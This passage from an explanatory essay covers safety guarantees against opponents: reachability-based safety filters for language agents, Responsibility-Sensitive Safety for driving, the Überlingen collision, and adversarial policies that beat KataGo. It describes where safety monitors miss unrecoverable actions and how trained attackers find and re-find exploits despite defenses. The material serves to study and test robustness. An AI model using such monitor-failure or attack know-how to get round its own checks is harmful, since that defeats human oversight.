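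The state in this game is z, the AI's internal representation of the conversation so far. The person's moves include typing a message, buying something or switching on the microwave. For each z, the bound Â(z) is the set of human actions the AI system must be ready for. The widest bound includes everything a person could do, but a developer can narrow it, for instance by excluding actions that people know will harm them. The analysis treats the person as a pursuer who chooses the worst action within the bound. Bajcsy and Fisac stress that this is a worst-case model, not an estimate of what people are likely to do.

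The bound can change with what the AI system says, unlike the walking speed in the corridor. Before the system warns the child about metal, the bound has to include the metal bowl, since the child may not know better. After the warning, the developer might exclude the bowl, but this is justified only if children heed such warnings.

Bajcsy and Fisac's theorem concerns an AI system that starts in a state the monitor judges safe under the fallback policy. If a safety filter then checks every action, the system never enters the failure set. This holds for any task policy and for any human behavior within the bound. The theorem makes two demanding presuppositions:

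- People must stay within the bound at every step.
- The monitor must be right about whether the fallback would succeed. If it approves an action from which the fallback cannot recover, the filter may act too late.

The theorem also defines failure as the internal states in which the AI system judges that harm may have occurred. Bajcsy and Fisac acknowledge that a chatbot may not notice the psychological effect of an offensive remark. Such harm could occur without violating the theorem.

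A monitor built from Bajcsy and Fisac's version of the Isaacs equation has a further problem, because the equation assumes the worst human action but averages over what the AI system may observe next. Suppose an action leads to a value of +10 in nine cases out of ten and −5 in the tenth. The average is 8.5, so the monitor would approve an action that leads to failure one time in ten. To get the guarantee in the theorem, the developer would have to assume the worst observation too.

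### Tests with language agents

Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2026) built filters of this kind for language agents in *From Refusal to Recovery*. Existing guardrails for language models usually block an output that looks dangerous, and the model then refuses to act. But refusing to steer a moving car can cause a crash, so Pandya and colleagues trained a monitor and a fallback together. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small language model, with reinforcement learning and called the result ReGuard.

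In the main experiment, a simulated car moves at constant speed past obstacles. At each step, the language model reads a description of the scene and steers left, right or straight ahead. Pandya and colleagues compared ReGuard with several alternatives, letting each one steer the car by itself. The "true state" version receives the car's exact position and heading instead of text, and serves as an upper bound. The "AI-judged" version learned from another language model's judgments of whether each action was safe. GPT-5 and GPT-4o had no special training.

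| Version | Reached the goal safely | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| True state | 85.2% | 13.2% |
| ReGuard | 77.3% | 18.8% |
| AI-judged | 44.4% | 55.6% |
| GPT-5, minimal thinking | 39.5% | 59.4% |
| GPT-4o | 31.7% | 68.2% |

Training on real outcomes was clearly better than training on a language model's judgments, but ReGuard's monitor still falls well short of what the theorem requires. It approved 44% of the actions from which ReGuard's fallback could not recover.

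Pandya and colleagues then used ReGuard as a filter around three language agents of different sizes, and it achieved the highest success rate with all three. They compared it with a retrained version of LlamaGuard, a guardrail that only detects danger and then stops. LlamaGuard had the lowest failure rate, but only because the simulation ended whenever it intervened, and a real car would have kept moving. Adding a recovery policy didn't help much because LlamaGuard's monitor checked only whether the next action would cause a crash, and by the time it detected one, it was often too late to recover.

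The second setting was a shopping site where the agent had to bring a cart under $50 by removing at most five items before checkout. In one run, the cart held seven items costing $469.89. An unprotected Llama agent first removed items priced at $68.50, $23.95 and $14.47. It could then remove only two of the remaining four, and the two cheapest cost $50.99 together, so it could no longer meet the budget. The agent had left the safe set two moves before checkout. It checked out at $118.98, while ReGuard finished the same cart at $40.94.

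ReGuard and GPT-4o each succeeded with seven of the eight starting carts, and the untrained Llama models succeeded with four or five. Eight carts are too few to distinguish these models reliably. Still, the result suggests that a capable model may handle a simple budget without a special filter, and the strongest models today are much more capable than GPT-4o.

In the third setting, the AI system could only advise a simulated driver, played by another language model. The filter raised the success rate from 44.9% to 64.2% with a cooperative driver, and from 26.4% to 41.6% with a driver who listened only to advice that sounded urgent. In both cases, the true-state version gave the filter the correct steering action, and the filter only had to phrase it persuasively. Most runs with the less receptive driver still failed, so a bound that assumes people follow good advice would have been wrong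 for this driver.

None of these experiments included an opponent. According to the appendix to the 2025 version of *From Refusal to Recovery*, the car had to avoid two fixed obstacles, and its motion was fully predictable. The shop didn't react to the agent, and the simulated driver was not trying to crash. The value function Pandya and colleagues trained maximizes over the agent's policy but doesn't minimize over anyone else's behavior. The results are therefore evidence that a filter can work from text, but not that it can withstand a hostile supplier. The method also provides no formal guarantee, according to the appendix.

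### If the dynamics are wrong

The corridor calculation assumed that the robot could retreat forever. Suppose it starts with its back to a wall that the developer left out of the model. Even the slow person, at 0.8 m/s, covers 3.2 m in 4 seconds, so the safe gap is 4.2 m instead of 1 m. The proof was valid, but it doesn't apply to this corridor. This objection is much stronger for conversations and markets, where nobody has equations comparable to the laws of motion.

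Control theorists can reply that the pursuer's move d may include errors in the model as well as the choices of other agents. Hsu and colleagues observe that some model with a large enough set D can reproduce any recorded history. In the extreme case, d is the next state, so anything can happen next. That model is never wrong, but it is useless because no agent is safe in it. A developer who enlarges D to cover ignorance gets a smaller safe set.

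Another reply is to learn from experience instead of writing equations, as Pandya and colleagues did. This requires a simulator that reliably reports whether harm occurred, and they say no such simulator exists yet for many kinds of agent.

For some parts of a software agent's work, however, the dynamics are simple. Removing an item from a cart lowers the total by the item's price, and each order raises the purchasing agent's committed spending by the order's amount. A developer could base a filter on spending alone, with a margin equal to the monthly budget minus the payments that nobody can reverse. As a fallback, the agent would pay nothing and ask an employee. This filter would limit theft without any model of how suppliers write, provided the payment system reports the true totals, including fees. It would not stop the agent from revealing the firm's highest acceptable price, because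 the filter doesn't monitor the conversation.

### If nobody knows the opponent's limits

Aircraft have a maximum thrust and can fly only within a limited range of angles, so engineers can justify a bound on what another aircraft will do. No similar limits apply to what a stranger may write in an email. Widening the bound for safety can leave the agent unable to do its job, which roboticists call the "freezing robot" problem. Hsu and colleagues recall prototype driverless cars that took the exit because they couldn't find a merge that was certain to be safe.

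The strongest reply is that a pursuit game at least forces the developer to state the assumptions that any safety claim makes about other agents. If the robot fails even though its speed, its sensors and the corridor were as described, the person must have exceeded 1.5 m/s or kept going for more than 4 seconds, so an investigator knows what to check. A claim based on average behavior gives less guidance, because it allows for some failures even when every assumption is true.

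This reply leaves open which bound the developer should choose. Bajcsy and Fisac suggest asking a language model to generate many possible human responses. That could reveal behavior the developer hadn't thought of, but it wouldn't establish a bound, because even a thousand responses may not include the one that does the damage, and a hostile person has a reason to look for it. Developers can also narrow the bound without guessing, for example by relying on traffic rules or physical barriers.

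### If the game is too large to solve

The traditional way to solve the Isaacs equation is to divide each variable into small steps and calculate V for every combination. With 100 steps per variable, the corridor has one variable and needs 100 entries, a state with three variables needs a million, and one with six needs a trillion. In Pandya and colleagues' driving experiment, each text description became an array of 370 × 1,024 numbers, which is far too many variables for a grid.

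Neural networks avoid the grid by learning to approximate V. In *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control* (2026), Feng, Sahin and colleagues train the network on short stretches of time, working backward from the final moment. They freeze each stretch before training the preceding one, which keeps errors from building up.

In one test, two cars must pass each other where a stalled vehicle blocks part of the road, and one has to give way early. From typical starting positions, the learned policy failed in 286 of 100,000 runs, while two earlier neural methods failed more than 96% of the time. In another test, a quadrotor modeled with 13 variables had to fly through a gate. Only the new method produced a safe set that passed a statistical check, though the verified part covered just 3.65% of all states. From most random starting states, failure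 was unavoidable because gravity would pull the quadrotor beyond its permitted vertical speed.

The largest problem had 80 variables, and the network classified about 2.1% of the unsafe states as safe. This problem splits into simple parts, so it has a known exact solution to check against. Problems that don't split this way may be harder, and nobody can check their answers as directly.

Feng and colleagues also tested a filter on a small physical car. The car crashed three times in its first lap of an unfamiliar track without the filter, but completed ten laps without a collision when the filter was on, despite a delay of about 50 milliseconds for computation and communication. In training for this test, the pursuer represented sideways drift and loss of control rather than another driver.

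These results weaken the objection that realistic games are impossible to solve, at least for vehicles. The method assumes that each player's move has a simple additive effect on the next state, which is reasonable for steering and acceleration but not for sentences. It also replaces the proof with a statistical check, and the one the quadrotor passed allows up to 1% of the states in the verified set to lead to failure.

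That 1% may be acceptable if chance determines where the agent starts. But an opponent who can influence the starting state may be able to steer the agent into a bad one. When a network learns the pursuer's moves as well as the agent's, a weak pursuer makes the agent look safer than it is. The developer then needs to try separately to beat the finished agent, for example with a trained attacker.

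## Limits on what an opponent is assumed to do

The robot in the corridor needed a starting gap of 1 m to 31 m, depending on how fast and for how long the person could approach. Many practical safety claims likewise cover the worst case within a bounded set of behaviors, a middle position between expecting usual behavior and allowing an opponent to do anything.

A developer can justify the bound on three grounds:

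- Physical limits: the opponent is unable to do more. A car can't brake harder than its tires grip the road, and a supplier can't send a message longer than the mail server accepts.
- Observed behavior: the opponent could do more, but nobody in the records did. Perhaps no supplier has ever raised a price by more than 30% in a month.
- Rules: the opponent could do more, but a law, contract or procedure forbids it. Drivers must stop at red lights, and suppliers must deliver what they invoice.

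Only physical limits restrain someone who wants to cause harm. Neither a contract nor the good behavior of past suppliers stops a thief. But physical limits alone often leave the agent unable to do its job, so developers also rely on records and rules.

### A safe distance from the car in front

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) is a well-known bounded worst case in driving. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua developed it at the driving-technology company Mobileye and presented it in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). They consider a car in the middle lane of a busy highway, which can't escape if the drivers around it close in. The only way to rule this out is to leave the car parked. Human drivers can't rule it out either. The law requires them to take reasonable care, and they make reasonable assumptions about everyone else. RSS turns this duty into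 formulas for five rules: don't hit the car in front, don't cut in recklessly, don't insist on the right of way, be careful where the view is limited, and avoid a crash if you can do so without causing another.

The rule about the car in front sets a minimum following distance. Suppose the rear car drives at speed v and the front car at speed w. The worst case has three parts:

- The front car suddenly brakes as hard as the bound allows, at h m/s². It travels w²/(2h) before it stops.
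- The rear car takes ρ (rho) seconds to respond. It may be speeding up at a m/s² during that time, so it travels vρ + ½aρ² and reaches a speed of v + aρ.
- The rear car then brakes at s m/s² or more. It travels at most (v + aρ)²/(2s) before it stops.

The rear car must stop behind the front car, so the smallest safe gap is

d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)²/(2s) − w²/(2h),

or zero if this is negative.

Two cars are travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h), one behind the other. The rear car has a response time of 1 s, may accelerate at 2 m/s² during that time, and then brakes at 4 m/s². It needs 20 + 1 + 60.5 = 81.5 m to stop. The gap it has to leave depends on how hard the front car is assumed to brake.

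| Assumption about the front car | Front car's stopping distance | Smallest safe gap |
|---|---|---|
| Never brakes | Doesn't stop | 1.5 m |
| Brakes at up to 6 m/s² | 33.3 m | 48.2 m |
| Brakes at up to 8 m/s² | 25 m | 56.5 m |
| May stop dead | 0 m | 81.5 m |

The formula gives zero for the top row because it compares only the places where the two cars stop. The 1.5 m shown there is the distance the rear car gains before then, 1 m while it speeds up and 0.5 m while it slows back to 20 m/s. *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (Koopman, Osyk and Weast, 2019) points out that the formula can miss a collision partway through the braking, and adds an equation for such cases. The original proof remains valid if the front car can brake harder than the rear car, an assumption that *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (Hasuo, 2022) describes as crucial.

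Wider bounds require longer gaps between cars, so a lane carries fewer of them. If every car is 5 m long and leaves exactly the required gap, a lane carries about 1,350 cars an hour under the 6 m/s² assumption and about 830 if the front car may stop dead.

Assuming narrower bounds on the front car's behavior means the proof rules out crashes in fewer situations. Suppose the rear car leaves a gap of 48.2 m and the front car then brakes at 8 m/s² instead of the assumed 6. If the rear car was speeding up at that moment, it hits the stopped front car at about 8 m/s. If the rear car was holding its speed, it stops with 3 m to spare. Exceeding the bound doesn't always cause a crash, but the proof no longer rules one out.

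Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to choose the value of h, because the rear car can't know what brakes the front car has. Weast (2020), writing for Intel in *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach*, argues that a car built to cover every possibility would have to follow every vehicle as if that vehicle had a race car's brakes. Physics doesn't set an obvious maximum either. Koopman and colleagues say that most cars can't brake harder than about 9.8 m/s², but that some tires grip well enough to exceed this and owners can fit stronger brakes. They warn that calling a value the worst case when it only usually holds "simply buries the problem".

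Koopman and colleagues propose dividing the operational design domain into small regions, such as flat dry road and icy hill, each with its own bounds and its own proof. The vehicle may still identify its region incorrectly. A developer can also shorten the gap by improving the rear car, without assuming anything more about other drivers. With the 0.3 s response time in Hasuo's example, the 56.5 m gap shrinks to 34 m. *Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services* (2026) applies RSS to driving software that runs partly outside the vehicle, where the concern is that delay lengthens the gap. In the example above, every extra 0.1 s of delay would add about 3.3 m.

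RSS deals with many cars by checking them one at a time. Each neighboring car sets an upper limit on the car's acceleration, and the car obeys the lowest limit. In the corridor, checking people separately was a mistake because two of them could trap the robot. Separate checks work in RSS because the rules make the rear driver responsible for the gap, so a car never has to speed up to escape someone behind it. They therefore depend on the rear driver following the rules. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues proved that there would be no accidents if all road users kept to the assumptions and responded properly. Hasuo compares the rules to a contract in which each driver may rely on the others to comply and must also comply.

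### Bounds from traffic records

IEEE 2846, a 2022 standard, sets out the minimum assumptions that an automated vehicle's safety model must make about other road users. These are limits on motion, such as a maximum speed or braking rate, and they must cover "reasonably foreseeable" behavior. Certad, Tschernuth and Olaverri-Monreal (2023), in *Extraction of Road Users' Behavior From Realistic Data*, explain that this means behavior that is technically possible and happens at a credible or measurable rate.

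Certad and colleagues show how to set limits on what other road users are assumed to do. For each driving situation, the developer lists the motions that could bring the other road user closer. For a car in front, the only such motion is braking, while for a pedestrian crossing the road the list includes speed and acceleration in both directions. The researchers then searched nearly three hours of drone recordings of 1,124 vehicles and 7,101 pedestrians, cyclists and other vulnerable road users on a university campus in Aachen. A script treated each car in turn as the automated vehicle, and the largest value it found for each motion became the limit.

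In 328 cases of one vehicle following another, the hardest braking was 2.01 m/s². In the example of two cars at 20 m/s, this bound would allow a gap of only 6 m, even with the correction by Koopman and colleagues. If the front car then braked at 6 m/s², the cars could crash. The campus has a speed limit of 50 km/h, and apparently no lead driver had to make an emergency stop during those three hours. Some bounds rest on even less evidence. Only three pedestrians walked along the road ahead of a car, and Certad and colleagues caution that the value for them may not be representative.

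A larger sample would help, but only slowly. If future cases resemble the recorded ones, the chance that the next case exceeds the largest of 328 is 1 in 329. A car that followed ten others a day would meet such a case about once a month. A developer would need about a million recorded cases to get a bound that only one case in a million exceeds. No number of cases would cover a driver who brakes hard to cause a crash.

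Records can also show how people share the work of avoiding each other. In *Learning Responsibility Allocations for Safe Human-Robot Interaction with Applications to Autonomous Driving*, Cosner, Chen and colleagues (2023) learned these shares from driving data and built them into control barrier functions. The vehicle can then assume that others will do their usual share, whereas under a worst-case model it would have to do all the avoiding itself.

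### Bounds that adjust to the person

A fixed bound on a person's actions is the same for an attentive driver and a distracted one. *Safety Assurances for Human-Robot Interaction via Confidence-aware Game-theoretic Human Models* (Tian, Sun and colleagues, 2021) presents a bound that narrows when a person behaves as a model predicts and widens when the person doesn't. The robot still computes a safe set from a pursuit game, but the game allows the human fewer moves.

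Their model is reactive. It assigns each path the human driver might take a reward R for speed, comfort, progress and avoiding a collision, and makes the probability of the path proportional to exp(βR). The number β (beta) measures how closely the driver follows the model. At β = 20 the driver nearly always picks one of the best paths, and at β = 0.1 the choice is close to random. The driver may also be a leader, who expects the robot to adapt, or a follower, who adapts to it. The monitor repeats three steps:

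- It uses the driver's recent motion to update the probabilities of each role and each value of β.
- It predicts the driver's next two seconds and drops every path with a probability of 0.001 or less.
- It takes the most extreme steering and acceleration in the remaining paths as the new bound, and uses the safe set for that bound.

If the driver does something unlikely under the model, low values of β become more probable. Nearly every path then stays within the bound, which widens again to include everything the car can physically do.

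Tian and colleagues compared this method with the full physical bound in simulated traffic. The table shows the override rate, which is how often the safety controller took over from the robot's planner.

| Simulated driver | Roundabout, full bound | Roundabout, adjusting bound | Highway, full bound | Highway, adjusting bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the model | 23.3 | 4.7 | 28.3 | 9.2 |
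| Follows it with errors | 29.8 | 7.3 | 43.2 | 17.4 |
| Ignores the robot | 42.1 | 41.7 | 64.8 | 62.3 |

There were no collisions with either bound. Each figure is an average over only 20 encounters, though, so the true collision rate for any one type of driver could be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence.

Two further tests show that the confidence estimate and the modeling of drivers' reactions both matter. When Tian and colleagues removed the confidence estimate and trusted the model completely, the robot collided with the driver who ignored it in 25% of encounters. When they kept the confidence estimate but used a passive model, in which nobody reacts to the robot, the override rate for a cooperative driver at the roundabout was 24.7, no better than with the full bound. A driver who makes room for the robot deviates from the passive model's predictions, so the bound never narrows.

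When applied to 200 recorded encounters between human drivers, the adjusting bound flagged fewer as unsafe than the full bound did, but it would still have forbidden some of the driving.

The method gains its efficiency by assuming that people don't change abruptly. It protects against drivers who are distracted or unusual from the start, but much less against someone who cooperates first and attacks later. Suppose the person in the corridor walks at 0.8 m/s until the robot accepts a gap of 1 m, and then speeds up to 1.5 m/s. The robot detects the change and widens its bound, but it now needs 3 m and has only 1 m. Any bound that narrows with experience has this weakness. If a state is safe under the narrow bound but not under the full one, then by definition an opponent who suddenly uses his full abilities can force a failure from there.

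The purchasing agent faces the same problem when a fraudster takes over the mailbox of a supplier that has sent honest invoices for five years. The agent could reasonably use the supplier's record to decide how closely to inspect deliveries, but it should confirm new bank details by phone however good the record is.

### An attacker defined by the regulator

In nuclear security, which deals with people who do want to cause harm, the regulator sets the limit on what attackers are assumed to do, rather than the site's operator. It writes a "design basis threat", which describes the attackers that the site must be able to withstand. In the United States, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's version includes well-trained armed attackers who may have help from an insider, use a vehicle bomb or attack computer systems. The public version leaves out details that would help someone plan an attack,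 such as the number of attackers. The commission also tests sites with mock assaults.

US rules exempt nuclear plants from designing against attacks by an enemy of the United States, such as a foreign government, and leave that defense to the government. When the Nuclear Regulatory Commission revised its design basis threat in 2007, which describes the attacks plants must defend against, it also left active defense against air attacks to the military and other federal agencies.

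This bound determines who must deal with which attacker. It depends on physical limits, intelligence about real groups, and a judgment about what a private company can be expected to do. A larger force could still attack, but the operator's safety case is sound if the operator states this and names who is responsible for stopping that force. A developer who excludes strong attackers without naming anyone leaves nobody responsible for them. For example, the firm with the purchasing agent might exclude attacks by foreign intelligence services, but it can't assume that a government is watching its mailbox for them.

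### Two crews and two rules

A collision over Überlingen in southern Germany shows how safety can fail when it depends on others keeping a rule. On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev passenger jet carrying 69 people and a Boeing cargo jet carrying two crew were flying at 36,000 ft on crossing paths. Both had TCAS, an onboard system that warns of nearby aircraft and, if a collision threatens, advises one crew to climb and the other to descend. BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), the official German report, reconstructs the last minute.

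| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 21:34:42 | TCAS warns both crews of traffic |
| 21:34:49 | The air traffic controller starts telling the Tupolev's crew to descend |
| 21:34:56 | As the Tupolev starts down, TCAS advises its crew to climb and the Boeing's crew to descend |
| 21:35:03 | The controller tells the Tupolev's crew again to descend |
| 21:35:10 | TCAS advises the Boeing's crew to descend faster |
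| 21:35:19 | The Boeing's crew reports its descent, but the controller doesn't notice |
| 21:35:24 | TCAS advises the Tupolev's crew to climb faster |
| 21:35:32 | The aircraft collide at 34,890 ft |

All 71 people died. The Tupolev's copilot had pointed out the TCAS instruction to climb, and the pilot in command had answered that the controller was guiding them down. The controller was handling two workstations alone and didn't know what instructions TCAS had issued.

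TCAS gives the two crews opposite advice so that they move apart. If only one crew follows it, the advice can be worse than none. Had the Boeing stayed at 36,000 ft and the Tupolev kept to its recorded path, the Tupolev would have passed about 1,100 ft below. Instead, the Boeing's crew followed TCAS and descended into the path of the Tupolev, whose crew was following the controller.

The rules were unclear, so it is too simple to say that one crew broke them. The Tupolev's operations manual gave air traffic control the highest priority in avoiding collisions, and BFU found the international rules incomplete and partly contradictory. Pilot and writer Albright (2012), in *Case Study DHL 611 & Bashkirskie Avialinii 2937*, notes that US regulations clearly put TCAS first while the international ones didn't address the conflict. According to the German broadcaster DW, European officials insisted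 after the crash that pilots had to follow TCAS, while Russian officials said that crews were supposed to weigh both instructions and decide for themselves. But TCAS works as designed only if crews respond in one way. FlightGlobal quotes BFU's report as saying that the only procedure after a TCAS advisory is to follow it.

The assumption that crews would follow TCAS had also failed before the Überlingen collision. In January 2001, two Japan Airlines aircraft carrying 677 people nearly collided after a controller contradicted TCAS, according to Albright. EUROCONTROL was already preparing *ACAS Bulletin 1* (2002) when the Überlingen collision happened. The bulletin describes several events in which crews responded inadequately to TCAS, including one in which a controller had given an instruction opposite to the advisory. These events would have been a defeater for a safety case that relied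 on compliance.

The BFU recommended that international rules require pilots to follow TCAS whatever a controller says. It also called for better crew training, including simulator exercises in Russia, and for a system that automatically shows controllers what TCAS has advised. These measures suggest that before a developer relies on a rule, there must be only one rule, the people it applies to must have learned it, and someone must be able to notice when they don't follow it.

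### Not at fault and not safe

FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism* reports that the Boeing's crew were the only people involved who escaped criticism. Their flight was still clearly unsafe. The BFU's report treats fault and safety as separate questions and states that its only purpose is to prevent further accidents, not to assign blame.

According to *Self-Driving Vehicle Verification Towards a Benchmark* (2018), Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) guarantees that a car which follows its policy won't be responsible for an accident, but not that there won't be one. People disagree about whether a safety case can rest on such a guarantee.

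One argument for guaranteeing only the car's own conduct is that no one can guarantee a car surrounded by others will never be in a collision. A guarantee about the car's conduct can be proved, and engineers can check it without predicting what everyone else will do. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues calculate that showing a fatality rate of one per billion hours by test driving would take about 30 billion miles, and that the driving would have to be repeated after any software change. Hasuo adds that with clear rules, manufacturers would know where their liability ends, which would make it easier to bring automated cars to market.

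The main argument against such limits is that a safety case makes a claim about outcomes, and people are injured whoever is to blame. Weast, who supports RSS, gives the example of a car with a green light that could drive into someone running the red. The other driver would be at fault, but the crash would be avoidable. One of the experts in *Principles and Reasons Behind Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios* (2025) likewise says that automated vehicles should detect red-light violations and brake in time. RSS allows for this by requiring the car to yield to a driver who takes the right of way and to avoid any crash it safely can. These rules make the car safer than a purely legal standard would, although people may learn to exploit a car that always yields, as in the game of chicken.

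Blame also depends on how it is defined. *CARGO* (2026) measures responsibility as the extra risk an agent created compared with a safer action, rather than by which driver broke a rule. Xiao, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles*, ask whether a careful and competent driver would have avoided the collision. They trained a simulated driver to cause crashes with a driving system and judged the results against three models of a careful driver. The system was at fault in 88.7% of collisions under their main model, 79.7% under a Japanese model and 97.1% under RSS. It was at fault under all three models in 73.8% of collisions and under none of them in 2.2%. The result for the remaining 24% depended on the model, so a developer who reports only collisions that were the system's fault should choose the model before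 the test and name it in the report.

A proof based on rules can still serve as one part of a safety case. The overall chance of harm is at most

P(harm while others keep within the bound) + P(others exceed the bound) × P(harm if they do).

RSS can bring the rate of crashes close to zero when other drivers stay within the assumed bound, but it doesn't establish how many crashes happen when they exceed it. If other drivers exceed the bound on one trip in 10,000, and one in 100 of those trips ends in a crash, there will be one such crash per million trips, and the automated car may be blameless in all of them. The developer needs evidence for both figures.

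In the purchasing agent's case, being blameless helps the firm only if the party at fault can repay the loss. If an established supplier overcharges, the contract entitles the firm to a refund, which it will probably get. If a fraudster diverts a payment, the firm loses the money even though the fraudster is entirely at fault.

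## Opponents trained to find failures

A developer who can't calculate the worst case can train an opponent to look for it. A trained attacker is an AI system trained to make one particular agent fail. Researchers call it an adversarial policy when the task is a game. It doesn't have to be good at the task. Some of the attackers described below beat the best Go programs but lose to amateurs.

The mathematical worst case is the largest chance of failure, F(π, b), over every b in the allowed set B. A trained attacker is a single b, the worst that one search found with the resources it had, so its win rate is only a lower bound on the worst-case failure rate. If it wins 60% of its games, the worst-case failure rate is at least 60% and may be 100%.

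### Training against a frozen agent

If both players learned at the same time, each would face an opponent that kept changing. The developer therefore freezes a copy of the agent, called the victim, and lets only the attacker learn. The victim is then part of the attacker's environment, so ordinary reinforcement learning applies. The attacker plays many games against the victim and receives a reward when the victim fails.

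In *Adversarial Policies* (2019), Gleave, Dennis and colleagues used this method on simulated robots. They note that freezing is realistic, because developers of safety-critical systems usually validate a model and then stop changing it. In one game, a humanoid runner tries to cross a finish line and a blocker tries to stop it. A normal blocker won 47% of the time. The trained attacker won 86% of the time without ever standing up. It lay on the ground in odd positions, and the sight of it made the runner stumble. When the researchers hid the attacker's position from the runner, the runner won 99% of the time.

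Strange behavior alone didn't have this effect, since blockers that lay motionless or moved at random won less than 1% of games. The attackers trained for less than 3% as many steps as their victims. The method worked poorly in sumo matches between four-legged robots, possibly because these robots have fewer joints for the victim to observe.

Training the runner further against the attacker cut the attacker's win rate from 87% to about 10%. But a new attacker, trained against the improved runner, won at least as often as the first had originally, this time by tripping the runner.

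### A superhuman Go program

The simulated robots were not very capable, so a stronger agent might have resisted such opponents. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) tested this on KataGo, the strongest publicly available program for the board game Go. KataGo combines a neural network with search, and the number of "visits" measures how much it searches before each move. With a few thousand visits, it is much stronger than any human.

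The attacker had gray-box access, meaning it could run KataGo's network on any position but couldn't see the weights. It trained against weak versions of KataGo first, then stronger ones as it improved. The first attacker tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game. Wang and colleagues added a rule against early passes and trained a second attacker, which found a different weakness. The second attacker lures KataGo into building a ring of stones around a small group, then captures the whole ring. KataGo often rates its chance of winning above 99% until one move before it loses the ring.

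This "cyclic" attack won 72% of 50 games even when KataGo used 10 million visits, which takes over an hour per move on good home hardware. A Go expert on the team learned the attack from game records. Without a computer's help, he won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server.

### Three defenses

An agent seems easy to defend in Go because the attacker has few legal moves, the program is already superhuman, and the defender knows which attack to expect. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defenses by training new attackers against each.

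KataGo's developer had already introduced the first defense. From December 2022, a small share of the games that KataGo played against itself started from cyclic positions. The original attacker stopped winning, but Tseng and colleagues found two new attacks on the December 2023 network. One was another cyclic attack. In the other, the "gift" attack, KataGo needlessly gives up two stones and then can't recapture because a rule forbids repeating an earlier position. The developer added examples of both attacks to KataGo's training, but a new attacker beat the May 2024 network.

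The second defense was a nine-round arms race. In each round, KataGo trained against the latest attacker, and then the attacker trained against the improved KataGo. The attackers used 18 times as much compute as the defenders. The final program still lost to its ninth-round attacker and, at low search levels, to two attackers from outside the arms race. It also became slightly weaker at ordinary Go, losing 66% of its games to the undefended version.

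For the third defense, the researchers trained a Go program with a vision transformer, a design that can relate distant points on the board directly. KataGo's convolutional network instead builds up its view of the board from small neighborhoods, which might explain why it misjudges large rings. The new program won two of three games against professionals but was also vulnerable to cyclic attacks.

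The table shows the attackers' win rates at different search levels. "Compute" is the total compute used to train the attacker, including any earlier attacker it started from, as a share of the compute used to train the victim.

| Defense | Attacker | Win rate (victim's visits) | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Original cyclic | 97% (4,096); 72% (10 million) | 10% |
| Added positions, December 2023 | Gift | 91% (512) | 6% |
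| Added positions, December 2023 | New cyclic | 65% (4,096); 27% (65,536) | 13% |
| Added positions, May 2024 | Newer cyclic | 75% (4,096); 56% (65,536) | 9% |
| Nine rounds | Ninth-round | 59% (4,096); 42% (65,536) | 26% |
| Nine rounds | Fresh attacker A | 81% (512); 4% (4,096) | 5% |
| Nine rounds | Fresh attacker B | 91% (512); 5% (4,096) | 9% |
| Vision transformer | Cyclic | 78% (65,536) | 467% |

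The defenses blocked the attacks they were trained on and made new attacks harder to find. But none stopped an attacker that could train against the defended program, even though an amateur can see how to counter these attacks.

It is unclear how far this result applies beyond Go. Tseng and colleagues expect tasks that are more open-ended and less well defined than Go to be harder to defend, but Wang and colleagues acknowledge that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable. The size of the problem also matters, since the cyclic and gift attacks worked only on boards of at least 11 × 11, though the attackers had little practice on smaller ones. A developer who can restrict an agent to a few simple situations may leave an attacker less to exploit.

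### Go programs since 2024

Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, mixed convolutional and transformer layers in one network. On 24 games from the original cyclic attacker, this cut the probability of a successful attack from 70% to 24%. The result shows that the network handles rings better, but the games were fixed in advance, so the attacker could not adapt to it. The vision transformer lost only 2.5% of games to the old attacker at 512 visits, but a newly trained attacker then beat it.

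KataGo released its first transformer networks in July 2026 and began using them in its main training run in August, according to its training site. The 2024 win rates may not apply to these networks. The vision transformer's losses suggest that switching to a transformer won't solve the problem by itself, but Tseng and colleagues didn't rule out that a much deeper transformer would.

In Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, KataGo's creator says added examples have corrected the vast majority of the positions the program used to misjudge. He still calls the research problem "unsolved" because rings of stones can combine with other features of a position in too many ways to list. He says people usually grasp the idea from a few examples, while networks seem to need examples of each variation.

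### No losses in a thousand games

After Wang and colleagues added the rule against early passes, their first attacker lost all 1,000 games against the defended KataGo. If an agent fails at rate r, the chance of n trials in a row without a failure is (1 − r)ⁿ. This falls below 5% once r exceeds about 3/n, so 1,000 games without a loss show, at 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below 0.3%. The second attacker then won all 1,048 games against the same program playing without search.

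Both results are correct. The 0.3% bound applies to games drawn from the same source as the test games, all of which came from the first attacker. Random trials measure the average of F(π, b) over some distribution of behaviors, while an opponent who chooses the trial can try to find its maximum.

Suppose again that the purchasing agent misreads one invoice in a million. A test with 3,000 randomly chosen invoices has a 0.3% chance of including such an invoice, but a fraudster can search for one. Training an attacker helps because it can learn from partial successes, such as an invoice that makes the agent hesitate over the bank details, instead of having to find the whole attack at once. Random trials are still the right evidence for honest suppliers, who aren't looking for a weakness.

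### From a failed search to a safe agent

A successful attack shows that the agent can fail. A failed search supports the claim that the agent is safe only if several premises hold:

- The test attacker could do everything the allowed set permits. An attacker that can only send invoices says little about one that can also open a supplier account.
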